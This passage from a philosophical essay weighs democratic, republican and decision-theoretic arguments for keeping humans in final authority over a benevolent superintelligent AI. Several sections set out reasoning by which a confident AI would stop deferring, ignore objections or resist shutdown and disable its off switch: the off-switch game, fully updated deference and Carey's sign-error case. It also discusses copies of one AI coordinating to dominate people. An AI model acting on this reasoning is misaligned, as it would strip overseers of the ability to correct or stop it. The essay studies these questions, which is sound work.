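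Those limits make the argument much weaker against Adelstein. The digital minds and wild animals he worries about aren't voters, and a people's right to govern itself badly doesn't extend to them. The democratic argument is strongest on matters such as village schools and opera, where roughly the same people make the decisions and bear the consequences.

Preventing a catastrophe rarely requires giving up authority permanently, though. The Romans gave Fabius great power for an emergency and could still reduce it. A parliament could likewise let an AI direct the response to an epidemic, acting within seconds and ignoring ministers for months, under a law that expired after a year. It would have to weigh lives against self-government only if the danger came from the power to take authority back, for instance because a usurper was about to seize the AI's off switch. In that case, it is hard to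 see how anyone could decide how many lives would justify giving up self-government.

### Human control and popular control

People who want humans to control AI often don't say which humans should. Suppose a company's AI runs a country's payment system and hospitals, and the company's chief executive controls the off switch. A human has final authority, but the citizens can no more overrule the chief executive than they could overrule the benevolent AI. If the argument from self-government counts against that AI, it also counts against this arrangement.

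Lazar thinks that society's dependence on the whims of technology executives already undermines collective self-determination. Kolodny's theory suggests that citizens ruled by a chief executive are subordinate to another person, while citizens ruled by a machine that no one controls may be subordinate to nobody. Someone who cared only about avoiding subordination might therefore prefer the machine. On either view, the democratic argument supports the principle of human final authority only in the form that gives final authority to the people.

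In September 2026 the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a way to give the public a say that neither companies nor governments control. On 12 September Amodei had called for AI companies to slow the pace at which their models improve and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Within hours Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed and made the same promise. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the companies still can't simply agree to slow down. American companies and officials fear that China would win, and the American and Chinese governments each fear that their own restraint would help the other.

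They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game named after a story of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave and be sure of catching a hare, which is a smaller meal. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, that racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and that slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* expects 4*p* from slowing down, so it will slow down only if *p* is above three quarters. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice even against a rival who was certain to slow down. In a stag hunt, both countries would rather slow down together, so each needs confidence that the other will do so.

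Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires verification and a witness every side finds credible. Evaluators brought in by a company, who judge it against its own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments.

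Such an assembly would give people who neither run companies nor govern states a say in a decision that now belongs to a few executives and officials, which is a gain by the standards of the democratic argument. The assembly could still be captured. Slater reports that the philosopher Lachlan Umbers, writing about legislatures of randomly chosen citizens, warned that wealthy interests could influence the experts who advise the members even if they couldn't profitably buy the members themselves. Many of the people who best understand frontier AI work for the companies whose pace the assembly would set.

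Slater thinks that randomly chosen citizens who make laws lack the public's authorization, however closely they resemble the public, because most people have no part in the decision. He would put their proposals to a vote of the whole public, and he points to Ireland, where a citizens' assembly helped set the question for a referendum on abortion. Humanity has no common electorate that could hold such a vote. Separate national referendums would come closer, but they would give a role back to the governments that Landemore and Tang want the assembly to be independent of.

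## The argument from freedom under a kind ruler

Kolodny's theory of equality seems to give citizens no complaint against an impersonal AI that nobody controls, but an older idea of freedom does. Philosophers call this idea republican, after ancient Rome rather than any modern party. The Romans contrasted the free person with the slave, who depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. A slave with an indulgent master might do as he pleased all day and still be a slave. The Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit, the idea's best-known modern defender, concludes that freedom is the absence of domination. On his view, someone who lives under another's power to interfere at will is unfree, even if the other never interferes.

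Pettit illustrates this with Torvald and Nora, the husband and wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Even if Torvald were full of goodwill towards Nora and regretted the power the law gave him over her, she could live as she wished only because he let her. In effect, Sparrow's 2023 paper puts a friendly superintelligence in Torvald's place and everyone else in Nora's.

### Power that nobody uses

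Sparrow takes his definition of domination from a book Pettit published in 1997. One party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it and deceiving someone about it. An AI that could tell every citizen a convincing lie would therefore have the capacity to interfere without police or weapons. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house, changing jobs and owning things. Only an agent can dominate, so a flood could ruin Marta's bakery without dominating her. Pettit counts something as an agent if it reliably pursues goals in varied circumstances, guided by its picture of the world. An AI government would easily pass that test, whether or not it was a person.

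Pettit uses "arbitrary" to describe power that nothing checks, though the word usually suggests capricious decisions. In 1997 he called interference arbitrary if nothing forced it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judged those interests. A benevolent AI would make no capricious decisions and might track those interests perfectly, but its power would still be arbitrary because nothing would force it to track them.

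On Pettit's view, interference doesn't dominate people who control it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, illustrates this with a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only after a day's notice. When she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice, but on his terms. If she kept the key longer because she thought it was good for him, she would dominate him.

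### The pet and the kind owner

Sparrow begins from Minsky's remark about pets. A dog may be free to roam the house, and a loving owner may never deny it a walk, but it runs and plays only because its owner allows it. Making a superintelligence friendly would change what it wanted to do to people without reducing its power over them. Since domination depends on that power, Sparrow concludes that people would be its slaves however well it treated them.

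A defender of friendly AI might answer that such an AI would interfere only for people's good, so its power wouldn't be arbitrary. Sparrow replies that a dictator who interferes only for people's good is still a dictator. Power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

The defender might then suggest that the AI should ask people what they want, listen to their deliberations and carry out their decisions. Sparrow sees some merit in this and does not object to AI as a tool for human purposes. But he thinks power must be "hostage to reason", which requires rulers to listen to citizens and justify their actions in terms citizens accept, and also requires that citizens be able to stop them if the justification fails to convince. Suppose an AI proposes to close the village schools, spends a year answering objections, fails to persuade people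 and closes the schools anyway. Although it listened, nobody could stop it. Assuming, as is usual, that a superintelligence could escape any human restraint, Sparrow concludes that even a friendly one would fail the second requirement.

Slater's Landru, which follows public opinion closely, raises the same problem. Simpson points out that Pettit's conditions for popular control might not require elections. They would be met if some method measured everyone's political preferences accurately and gave them equal influence, and if citizens stood ready to resist a government that ignored the results. Simpson suggests that web searches and social media posts might one day replace votes. On this view, citizens under Landru would not need ballots, but they would still need the ability to resist. Pettit himself values elections partly because they remind people of their power.

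Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test". Free citizens can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere. Sparrow notes that an AI probably won't have eyes, and that looking into its security cameras is unlikely to reassure anyone. He expects people to pander to the AI, as cats and dogs work to please their owners, and to struggle to make plans while worrying about its reaction.

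This is plausible for an AI that might lose its goodwill, but much less so for the benevolent AI. If people knew that it would never punish an insult or reward flattery, they would have no reason to grovel. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, could reply that the eyeball test takes an agent's power to interfere as given and checks whether people have enough protection against it, and that the AI's own kindness doesn't count as protection. That makes the verdict consistent, but the test then gives readers no independent reason to think that depending on a reliably good will makes people unfree.

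### An AI that could never want to harm people

The hardest objection Sparrow considers comes from Yudkowsky's ideal of an AI that never stops wanting to serve humanity. Sparrow admits this case pushes republican intuitions "to their limits". He answers that people would still be subject to the AI's whims, because it could harm them if it wanted to. For them to be free, the AI would have to be *unable* to act against human interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to.

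Pettit's theory contains the same distinction. Simpson quotes him as holding that only outside checks end domination, by removing the option to interfere or putting it "cognitively off the menu". Elsewhere Pettit allows that an inner check can also end domination if it disables the agent, as a phobia does. A landlord who thinks it rude to walk in on his tenants could still walk in tomorrow, but one with a paralysing fear of heights can't walk in on the tenant of his rooftop flat, whatever he thinks of her. An AI that behaved well on principle would be like the polite landlord, even if its principles never changed.

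Sparrow doubts that engineers could give a superintelligence anything like the phobia. He also suspects that a mind with such limits might not be a genuine agent, and warns that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own. These are mostly doubts about whether the design would work, so Anna could share them all and would drop them if the engineers succeeded.

A better answer depends on what exactly the AI is unable to do. An AI that can't act against what *it* takes to be people's interests can still close Marta's bakery for the sake of her health. Pettit's standard is people's interests as they themselves judge them, so the AI would have to be unable to act against people's decisions, including a decision to switch it off. But people who could rely on that would already have final authority. Sparrow's answer therefore succeeds against a permanently kind AI but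 not against a permanently obedient one, which the principle of human final authority allows anyway.

### Has anyone ever been free?

If the mere ability of others to interfere makes people unfree, then perhaps everyone has always been unfree, and a superintelligence would make little difference. Simpson imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. Simpson argues that the slave still lives by their joint permission, since he would be at their mercy if they had a change of heart. Everyone else is in much the same position, because everyone lives among people who could gang up on them.

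Simpson finds the same problem in Pettit's politics. To keep the state from dominating them, the people must be strong enough to resist it, but a people that strong could crush any one of its members. Kolodny has made a similar objection. Simpson concludes that we can be free while others have power over us, as long as their virtue restrains them. If he is right, this is a serious problem for Sparrow, because the benevolent AI is more virtuous than anyone's neighbours.

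Lovett and Pettit reply with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could overpower her, and two of them may even want to. But they can't act together until each knows what the other wants and they share a plan, and sounding out a stranger about an assault is risky. So they don't yet have the power to attack her. Lovett and Pettit contrast this with a café in a southern American state in the early twentieth century, where the white customers all know that if one of them orders a Black visitor to leave, the rest will back him up. Those customers dominate the visitor even if they let him drink his coffee. Pettit has since argued more generally that an agent dominates you if it can interfere with you now, and that the possibility of such an agent coming to exist is only a danger, which should worry you according to how likely it is.

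This reply is more convincing for AI than for the three masters, who could easily agree to act together. A ruling superintelligence would already have the power, because it would need no accomplices. People today face a risk of domination by a superintelligence that a company may build in ten years, but they are not yet dominated by it. And if the jogger is safe because potential attackers can't easily combine, her freedom doesn't depend wholly on her neighbours' virtue, so it is no precedent for relying on a ruler's virtue.

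The same reasoning suggests testing proposals to divide power among several AIs by how hard it would be for the AIs to combine. Suppose twelve AIs share control of a country's infrastructure and none could seize it alone. If they are copies of one model, each may be able to predict what the others want and what plan they would choose, so they would be more like the café customers than the strangers in the park. Rost suggests that several superintelligences with different aims might check one another, but leaves open how this would affect domination. It is also unclear how hard it must be for them to combine. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks that republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague to say for certain.

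### Interference that will almost certainly never happen

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that an interference nobody expects should hardly count against freedom. Simpson places them among critics who think a theory based on the probability of interference over time can explain everything valuable in the republican idea. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could crush all his neighbours but lives alone, gathering food and meditating. In Kramer's view, the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free. A superintelligence that took no interest in people would be like this giant. Sparrow, by contrast, thinks people would be unfree merely by living alongside such a machine.

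Suppose that under parliament Marta faces a 2% risk each year that the government will wrongly interfere with her life, and that under the benevolent AI the risk is one in a million. Over sixty years, the chance that this happens to her at least once would be about 70% under parliament and 0.006% under the AI. On a theory like Carter's or Kramer's, she would probably be much freer under the AI.

Lovett and Pettit want the chance of non-interference to be as high as possible if the ruler turns against someone, however unlikely the ruler is to do so. If a minister turned against Marta, the courts, the newspapers and the voters might stop him nine times out of ten. Nobody could stop the AI if it turned against her. Parliament is therefore better by their measure, although Marta is far more likely to suffer under it.

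Pettit defends this measure with an argument about adapting to power. Isaiah Berlin, the British philosopher who defended freedom as non-interference, pointed out that a prisoner can't free himself by learning to like prison, so freedom can't be just the absence of obstacles to what someone happens to want. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, extends Berlin's picture of freedom as a set of open doors. He argues that even if every door is open, a doorkeeper who could shut any of them is ultimately in charge. If only the probability of interference mattered, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master, which Pettit finds as absurd as a prisoner freeing himself by learning to like prison.

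The argument is strong when the master is a human with moods, but nobody could flatter the benevolent AI into anything, so Marta couldn't win a false kind of freedom by pleasing it. Pettit could still say that her choices depended on its will, but a critic could accept this and deny that it made her less free. Simpson warns of a standoff over words, in which one side says of the master, "She will not interfere, but she could," and the other says that she could interfere but will not.

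Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, suggests a middle position, in which a benevolent master reduces the value of the slave's freedom rather than the amount. Republicans also disagree among themselves. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, defines unfreedom in terms of a *risk* of arbitrary interference, and an AI known to be reliable would presumably pose very little risk. Pettit gives good reason to think that Marta loses something under the AI, whether or not we call it freedom, but he doesn't show that the loss outweighs sixty years of much better treatment.

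### A veto or a ban?

Sparrow concludes that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do that research. This goes well beyond requiring that humans keep final authority. The republican theory requires only that people can check whoever has power over them. A city council that can dismiss its water-system AI meets that requirement, however intelligent the AI is. Sparrow reaches his stronger conclusion by also assuming that no human check would hold against a superintelligence.

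If that assumption is true, a legal veto would not preserve freedom. A parliament could keep all its powers and consult a superintelligence only for advice, and the AI would still dominate the country if it could take control whenever it liked. Republicans usually try to end domination by reforming institutions, but Rost similarly argues that no reform can remove it if the gap in ability is itself the source. He thinks the theory would need new work to say what contesting such a ruler could mean. If the assumption is false for some powerful AIs, people could build those and keep a working veto over them. The republican argument therefore supports a ban if the assumption is true for a particular AI, and human final authority if it is false.

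Even where a ban would be necessary to preserve freedom, other goods might count against it. Sparrow says that the benefits of a friendly superintelligence would have to be "spectacular indeed" to justify the loss of freedom, but he allows that people should perhaps accept being its pets in some circumstances, which he doesn't specify. A ban would also have to be enforced worldwide, and republicans would have to ask who could check a body powerful enough to enforce it.

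The argument is narrower than Sparrow's conclusion in another way, because Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable only when it threatens people's basic liberties. The constitutional guardian, which only strikes down laws, couldn't interfere directly in Marta's bakery. It could strike down a law that protected her from her landlord, so it would have some power over her, though far less than an AI president has. If its mandate covered only the design of the currency, it would have almost no power over her, and a republican would have little objection to it. Peter would still object that the people had lost the final say on something that was theirs to decide, but for that he needs the argument from self-government.

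### When a few humans hold the switch

The republican argument applies to human rulers as much as to AI. Pettit thinks that groups can dominate people as individuals can, and he calls for citizens to share control equally. Suppose the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* had ten members who could direct its army of superintelligences as they pleased. Everyone else would live by the committee's permission, as they would under an AI that answered to nobody. Sparrow suspects that writers on friendly AI overlook such power partly because organisations with a great deal of it fund their work. Even if he is right, their arguments could still be sound, but his own argument would apply to those organisations if they came to control a superintelligence.

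The committee may well be worse than the benevolent AI. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for governments, under which a citizen who loses out should have reason to think the decision wasn't necessarily due to ill will. If the state builds a prison behind Marta's house, she should be able to see it as bad luck under a fair system. Under the committee, she might reasonably suspect one of its members disliked her. She would know that the benevolent AI didn't. Both rulers would have unchecked power, but the committee would be more likely to abuse it. A republican would reject both, but someone forced to choose would have good reason to choose the AI.

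Giving control to the whole people brings back Simpson's problem, because the majority might then dominate everyone else. Pettit answers that a people controls its government as a team with a few prepared plans, such as voting in elections and protesting against abuses. Following the rules of the road lets drivers jointly avoid collisions, but it doesn't enable them to jointly attack cyclists, because they have no plan for doing so. A powerful AI could supply such a plan. If a majority could be sure that it would obey any order, they could quickly ruin any person they chose.

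Pettit's answer would therefore work better for a people that could stop or dismiss an AI than for one that could command it to do anything. His theory supports popular control with limits on what even a majority may order. An AI enforcing those limits could become another guardian that citizens can't remove. To prevent this, citizens could keep the power to change the limits by a slow procedure, such as the supermajority referendum that Pettit suggests for protecting basic liberties and the means of popular control.

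## The argument from uncertainty about what people want

Republicans want people to be able to stop an AI whatever it intends. Another argument for human control is that the AI itself has a reason to let them. The AI exists to do what people want, but it can't be certain what that is, and people know more about what they want than it does, so it should let them overrule it. This argument supports a standing principle only if the uncertainty is permanent. In that case the AI would always have a reason to give way, even after somebody had proved its good intentions. The argument would then give grounds for the principle to someone like Anna, who cares about results and is unmoved by appeals to democracy or republican freedom.

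### Machines that don't know their goal

The best-known version of the idea is the design in Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. People are bad at stating objectives completely. Russell (2022) remarks in *If We Succeed* that this is why someone with three wishes from a genie always uses the third to undo the first two.

Russell's design follows three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which for Russell includes commands, permissions, inaction and social structures as well as choices.

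Russell and his colleagues describe this relationship as an assistance game. The simplest version has one human and one robot, who share a payoff that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each thing she might want and revises those probabilities as it watches her. Unlike a human employee, it has no interests of its own, so it has no reason to ignore what it learns.

### The off-switch game

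*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem of shutdown to a single decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human might be positive or negative. It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch and going ahead. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims for the best result for the human, but only she knows what the action is worth.

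Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will say yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain comes from avoiding bookings that Alice would have regretted.

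Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does better by bypassing a human who always judges correctly what is good for her. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, letting her decide is strictly better, even when the robot is very confident. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is equally likely to be worth any amount between −10 and 90 to Alice. Rob is then 90% sure that she wants it, but asking her has a slightly higher expected value than booking outright, 40.5 compared with 40.

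The proof assumes that the human has reasons for what she does. A robot that regarded being switched off as a random event, like a lightning strike, would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to allow it. The proof also assumes that she never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler an off switch.

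### How learning changes the answer

Simpler numbers make it easier to see when a robot should stop deferring. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10 to people. The AI thinks it is good with probability *p*, and people misjudge it with probability *e*. The AI then expects the following:

Acting: 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

Deferring: 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*

In the second line, the first term covers good actions that people approve, and the second term covers bad actions that they approve by mistake. Actions that people refuse have a value of zero. If *p* is above one half, the AI should defer only if people's chance of being wrong, *e*, is less than its own, 1 − *p*.

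The table gives the results when people are wrong 10% of the time.

| | AI is 70% sure | AI is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting | 4 | 9.8 |
| Value of deferring | 6 | 8.9 |
| Bad actions people stop, per 100 proposals | 27 | 0.9 |
| Good actions people stop, per 100 proposals | 7 | 9.9 |

The two columns differ only in the AI's confidence, since people judge equally well in both and the stakes are the same. When the AI is 70% sure, the human veto prevents 27 harmful actions and blocks 7 good ones. When it is 99% sure, the veto blocks eleven good actions for every harmful one. Anna reasoned the same way when she voted to remove the off switch.

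Neth points out that an AI can listen to people's objections without giving way to them. If the AI is 70% sure that an action is good and people object, its confidence should fall to about 21%, so it will stop. If it is 99% sure, the same objection should lower its confidence only to about 92%, so it will go ahead even though it has taken the objection into account.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait for the human is

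σ²*S* − |μ|*C*

Here *C* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess, and *S* measures how strongly her approval responds to the action's real value. The first term is the robot's gain from her knowledge, and the second is its loss from her mistakes. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks towards zero, and only the loss remains if she sometimes errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of belief and human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics.

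### Deference that fades

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the human wants. In their simulations the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only if it was the best one available. They also proved that a robot making the best use of its information obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. The worse the human's judgement, the more she eventually gains from a robot that sometimes disobeys, though the robot takes longer to learn from her.

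In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out some of the things the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. For example, an AI that plans reservoirs might account for cost and water quality but not for people's attachment to a valley. It would then treat their objections to flooding the valley as mistakes. Milli and colleagues therefore want robots to err on the side of obedience for now, as a transitional safeguard, and in the long term to decide intelligently when to follow orders.

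*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers an error in the AI's goal. The AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and a human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the AI counts the −50 as +54. A faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human orders and ignores her instruction to shut down, because it counts both outcomes as good. The −50 outcome therefore happens 5% of the time, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 that people could gain at best.

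If engineers instead wire the AI to shut down on command, people can expect to gain 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting down any AI that disobeys. This protection fails if the AI can get around the button. Carey concludes that the theorems about deference are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", and he wants engineers to build the button as a small, separate module whose code they can verify.

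Such a button would work no matter how certain the AI was, which is what a supporter of human final authority needs. But Carey wants it in case engineers have made a mistake, and in the benevolent AI case they haven't made one. His argument therefore gives Peter no new reason to keep the switch, though it gives Ruth a good one, since she doubts that inspectors could ever rule out such mistakes.

Neth shows that a small amount of human error can end deference even when the AI has no faults. Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, but now her answer has a small chance of not reflecting her real preference, perhaps because she is deceiving herself. Once that chance passes about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. For any error rate above zero, a confident enough Rob will stop asking. Neth is especially worried about choices that nobody can reverse, such as a plan to stop climate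 change that permanently turns the sky orange.

The sharpest form of this criticism is the *Problem of fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply from Yudkowsky's organisation to Russell's research group. Suppose an AI thinks that people want one of three things and that they know which. It starts working on the second, and its programmers move towards the off switch. The AI infers that it chose wrongly and lets them switch it off, as Russell would hope.

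But the AI could have done better by studying people until it knew which of the three they wanted, and then pursuing that more effectively than they could. Once it had learned everything it could from them, it would have no further reason to defer. An AI that expected to reach this point might even resist being switched off now, since shutdown would prevent it from using what it was going to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, which is that a robot with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

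Engineers can't solve this by making people's wishes impossible to discover, because that also removes the reason to consult people. In the worked example, *e* = 0.5 when people's decisions are no better than a coin toss. An AI that could never become more than 70% sure would then expect 4 from acting and 2 from deferring, so it would act despite its remaining doubt. An AI has reason to defer only while people can tell it something it doesn't know, and a capable AI will learn what they can tell it.

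### What Russell claims

Under Russell's second principle, the machine is *initially* uncertain about what people want, and he doesn't claim that it always will be. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he accepts that a machine can average over any uncertainty it has no way to resolve, and then behave as if it had a definite goal. He replies that machines will keep receiving evidence about what people want. That explains why an AI should consult people while it has something to learn, but not why it should give way to them afterwards.

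In 2022 Russell described the problem of AI control as "retaining power, forever" over entities far more powerful than people. Yet his three principles mention only people's preferences, so a machine would respect human authority only as far as those preferences required. He fears that people could become feeble because machines manage everything for them, and says the machines may volunteer to stand back so that people have to exert themselves. Human authority would then depend on the machines' judgment of what is good for people.

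A follower of Russell could reply that people want to make their own decisions, and that a machine would learn this. If people value deciding for themselves at *v*, deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e* + *v*, so an AI that is 99% sure will still defer if *v* is above 0.9. Unlike uncertainty, this reason to defer doesn't weaken as the AI learns. But the AI would weigh it against other goods. If the action were worth ±1,000, *v* would have to be above 90, and the AI would judge whether it was. Anna could accept all of this and still vote to remove the switch.

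### Can the uncertainty last?

Engineers could build an AI that was more uncertain about what people want than its evidence warranted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens a robot's incentive to wait but lowers the value it can produce, and that the loss grows when the robot has more options. A society that did this to a benevolent AI would deliberately make it wrong about what people want. Someone might accept this loss for the sake of control, but they would need a reason for wanting control other than the AI's uncertainty.

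A more natural source of lasting doubt is that people change their minds. Russell asks whether a machine built in 2022 should serve a person's 2022 preferences, their 2035 preferences or some average over time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same problem for AI trained on people's moral judgements, and adds that only some changes should count. The AI should probably follow later judgements that reflect more thought, but perhaps ignore those that changed because the person was no longer considering all the information.

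Because what people want changes, an AI can never finish learning it, but that doesn't give people final authority. Suppose the AI is 99% sure what people want, and there is a 5% chance each year that they switch to the opposite view without its noticing. Its confidence falls to about 94% after one year and just under 90% after two. If people misjudge 10% of proposals, deferring to them is then slightly better than acting on its own judgment, so the AI asks them. If they approve, its confidence goes back up to nearly 99%, and it can ignore them for another two years. The AI would be using people to measure public opinion, and it would decide when to ask them. If it could also follow their conversations, it might learn enough that way never to need to ask.

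An AI may also change what people want. Russell worries that a machine could gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as propaganda does. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if engineers judge an AI only by how well it satisfies people's expressed preferences, they can't tell whether it respects people or has shaped what they want. This is a strong objection to measuring alignment by satisfaction, but it hardly shows that an AI will always be uncertain about what people want, because an AI that shapes people's wishes will know them better. The objection supports human control as a precaution against manipulation, but the benevolent AI wouldn't manipulate anyone.

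Even an AI that never manipulated people couldn't avoid influencing what they want. If it funds opera in every school, more people will grow up loving opera, and the same goes for football. Either policy might produce a generation pleased with what it got. Even if the AI could forecast both outcomes perfectly, people's preferences wouldn't settle which policy to adopt, because they depend on the policy. The AI could choose by some other standard, such as which generation would be happier. If no such standard favours either policy, someone still has to choose, and nothing so far shows that it must be the people.

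Disagreement leaves a similar gap. Suppose a country can fund only one of schools, hospitals or opera. A third of citizens rank them in that order, a third prefer hospitals, then opera, then schools, and a third prefer opera, then schools, then hospitals. Two thirds of the country prefer schools to hospitals, two thirds prefer hospitals to opera, and two thirds prefer opera to schools. Even if an AI knew every citizen's ranking exactly, there would be no fact about which option the majority wants most. Russell lists how to combine different people's interests among the open questions for his approach, along with how to treat the preferences of evil people.

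Someone has to choose a rule for settling such disagreements, but that could be the AI. It might draw lots, give each group a turn, or use Adelstein's parliament of moral theories, and it might settle them more fairly than any existing legislature. Disagreement therefore shows that knowing what each person wants isn't enough to govern, but, like change and influence, it doesn't show that people must have the final say.

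### Ends that people make by deciding

Some ends don't exist until people decide on them. When a new country needs a flag, designers may produce twenty good ones, but none is its flag until the country chooses it. An AI might perfectly predict which design would win a referendum, but its prediction wouldn't make that design the flag, just as an accurate opinion poll doesn't make anyone president.

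Larger questions can be like this too. A country may have to choose between growing richer and keeping its villages alive, when either would be reasonable. Its citizens may have leanings, but if Zhou is right about collective wills, they have no settled common aim for an AI to discover until they have argued it out.

The off-switch game assumes that an action already has a value before the human responds, and that her response is evidence of that value. If people make an end by deciding on it, their response helps to create the value. Suppose the AI thinks people will approve a proposed national flag with probability *q*, and that an approved flag is worth 10. Asking them is worth 10*q*. An imposed flag lacks the value that comes from the country choosing it, so acting without asking isn't worth the 20*q* − 10 that the game would give it if imposing an unwanted flag were worth −10. If an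 imposed flag is worth 0 at most, asking is better even when *q* is 0.99. People may still choose an ugly flag, but they can't misjudge a value that their own decision creates.

In this case the AI's reason to defer doesn't fade as it learns, because even if it knew everything about the citizens, only their decision could settle the question. This is a claim about who has the right to decide, so it concerns legitimacy. It resembles the reading of Raz's independence condition on which a people may care more about choosing its common aims than about choosing them correctly. Slater made the same point about Landru's predictions.

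Peter can therefore accept everything the off-switch game shows about knowledge and keep his objection. But he then relies on the argument from self-government, with its weak step from one person's authorship of her life to a people's authorship of its laws. Anna may also say that the special value of a chosen flag is just another form of *v*, a satisfaction that people get from deciding. If she is right, a large enough benefit could outweigh it. To answer her, Peter has to show that citizens have a claim to make such decisions apart from the satisfaction they get from making them, and facts about what the AI knows can't show that.

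The argument also applies only to questions whose answers depend on what people want. How a disease spreads doesn't depend on that, and if Adelstein is right that an AI could discover moral truths, what people owe to wild animals may not either. Moral truths might still permit many ways to live, as they presumably permit many designs for a flag.

Where it applies, the argument does support a lasting power to decide. Preferences can be recorded once and updated, but people who haven't been born yet can't have made their choices in advance. If a country decides in 2030 to keep its villages, its citizens in 2080 may not share that aim and may want to decide differently.

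A benevolent AI might accept all this, hold a referendum on every such question, faithfully carry out the results, and keep authority over everything else. But most political questions mix matters of fact with matters for citizens to settle. Closing a village school, for example, raises the factual question of whether it would harm the children's reading, but also the question of whether the country should be one with villages, which is for its citizens to settle. Whoever sorts questions into these two kinds has great power, like the constitutional guardian that decides which questions are constitutional. If the AI has the last word on the sorting, it can take any decision away from the people by classing it as a matter of fact. If the people have the last word, they will sometimes vote on matters of fact and get them wrong.

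## Whether a people can give away final authority

If the people have the final say on everything, they could presumably vote to give it away. Suppose the bill to remove the AI's off switch goes to a referendum. The campaign is honest, every adult can vote, and passing the bill is irreversible because nobody could then take power back from the AI. Seven million people vote for the bill and three million against. Teslo asked where the consent of most of humanity would enter into a handover. In this country most voters have plainly consented, but it is less clear that their vote gives the AI a right to rule permanently.

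On a consent theory like Simmons's, the AI would gain no right to rule the three million who did not vote yes. Suppose instead that all ten million vote yes. Anyone who still thinks the vote is insufficient has to object to what the voters agreed to, or point to other people who will have to live with it.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited parliamentary power. If the power is "continuing", every later parliament has it too, so no parliament can give it up. If it is "self-embracing", a parliament can use it to limit itself permanently. Both ideas are coherent, and a people's final authority could be of either kind, so logic alone doesn't settle whether a people can give it away.

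### Hobbes's contract

In Hart's terms, Hobbes thought the people's authority was self-embracing. In *Leviathan*, people set up a sovereign by agreeing with one another to treat whatever he does as their own act, so a subject who accuses the sovereign of wronging him is accusing himself. The majority's choice of sovereign binds the minority too, because everyone who joined the assembly tacitly agreed to accept it. Hobbes allows no way out, because people would disagree about when to use it. With nobody entitled to settle that disagreement, they would return to the war they set up the sovereign to escape.

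Supporters of the bill can say much the same about the off switch. Two parties might fight over it if they disagreed about whether the AI had failed. If removing the switch ends that danger, voters want the removal to be permanent, and a theory that rules this out restricts their freedom. People already make irrevocable choices, such as giving a kidney to a brother.

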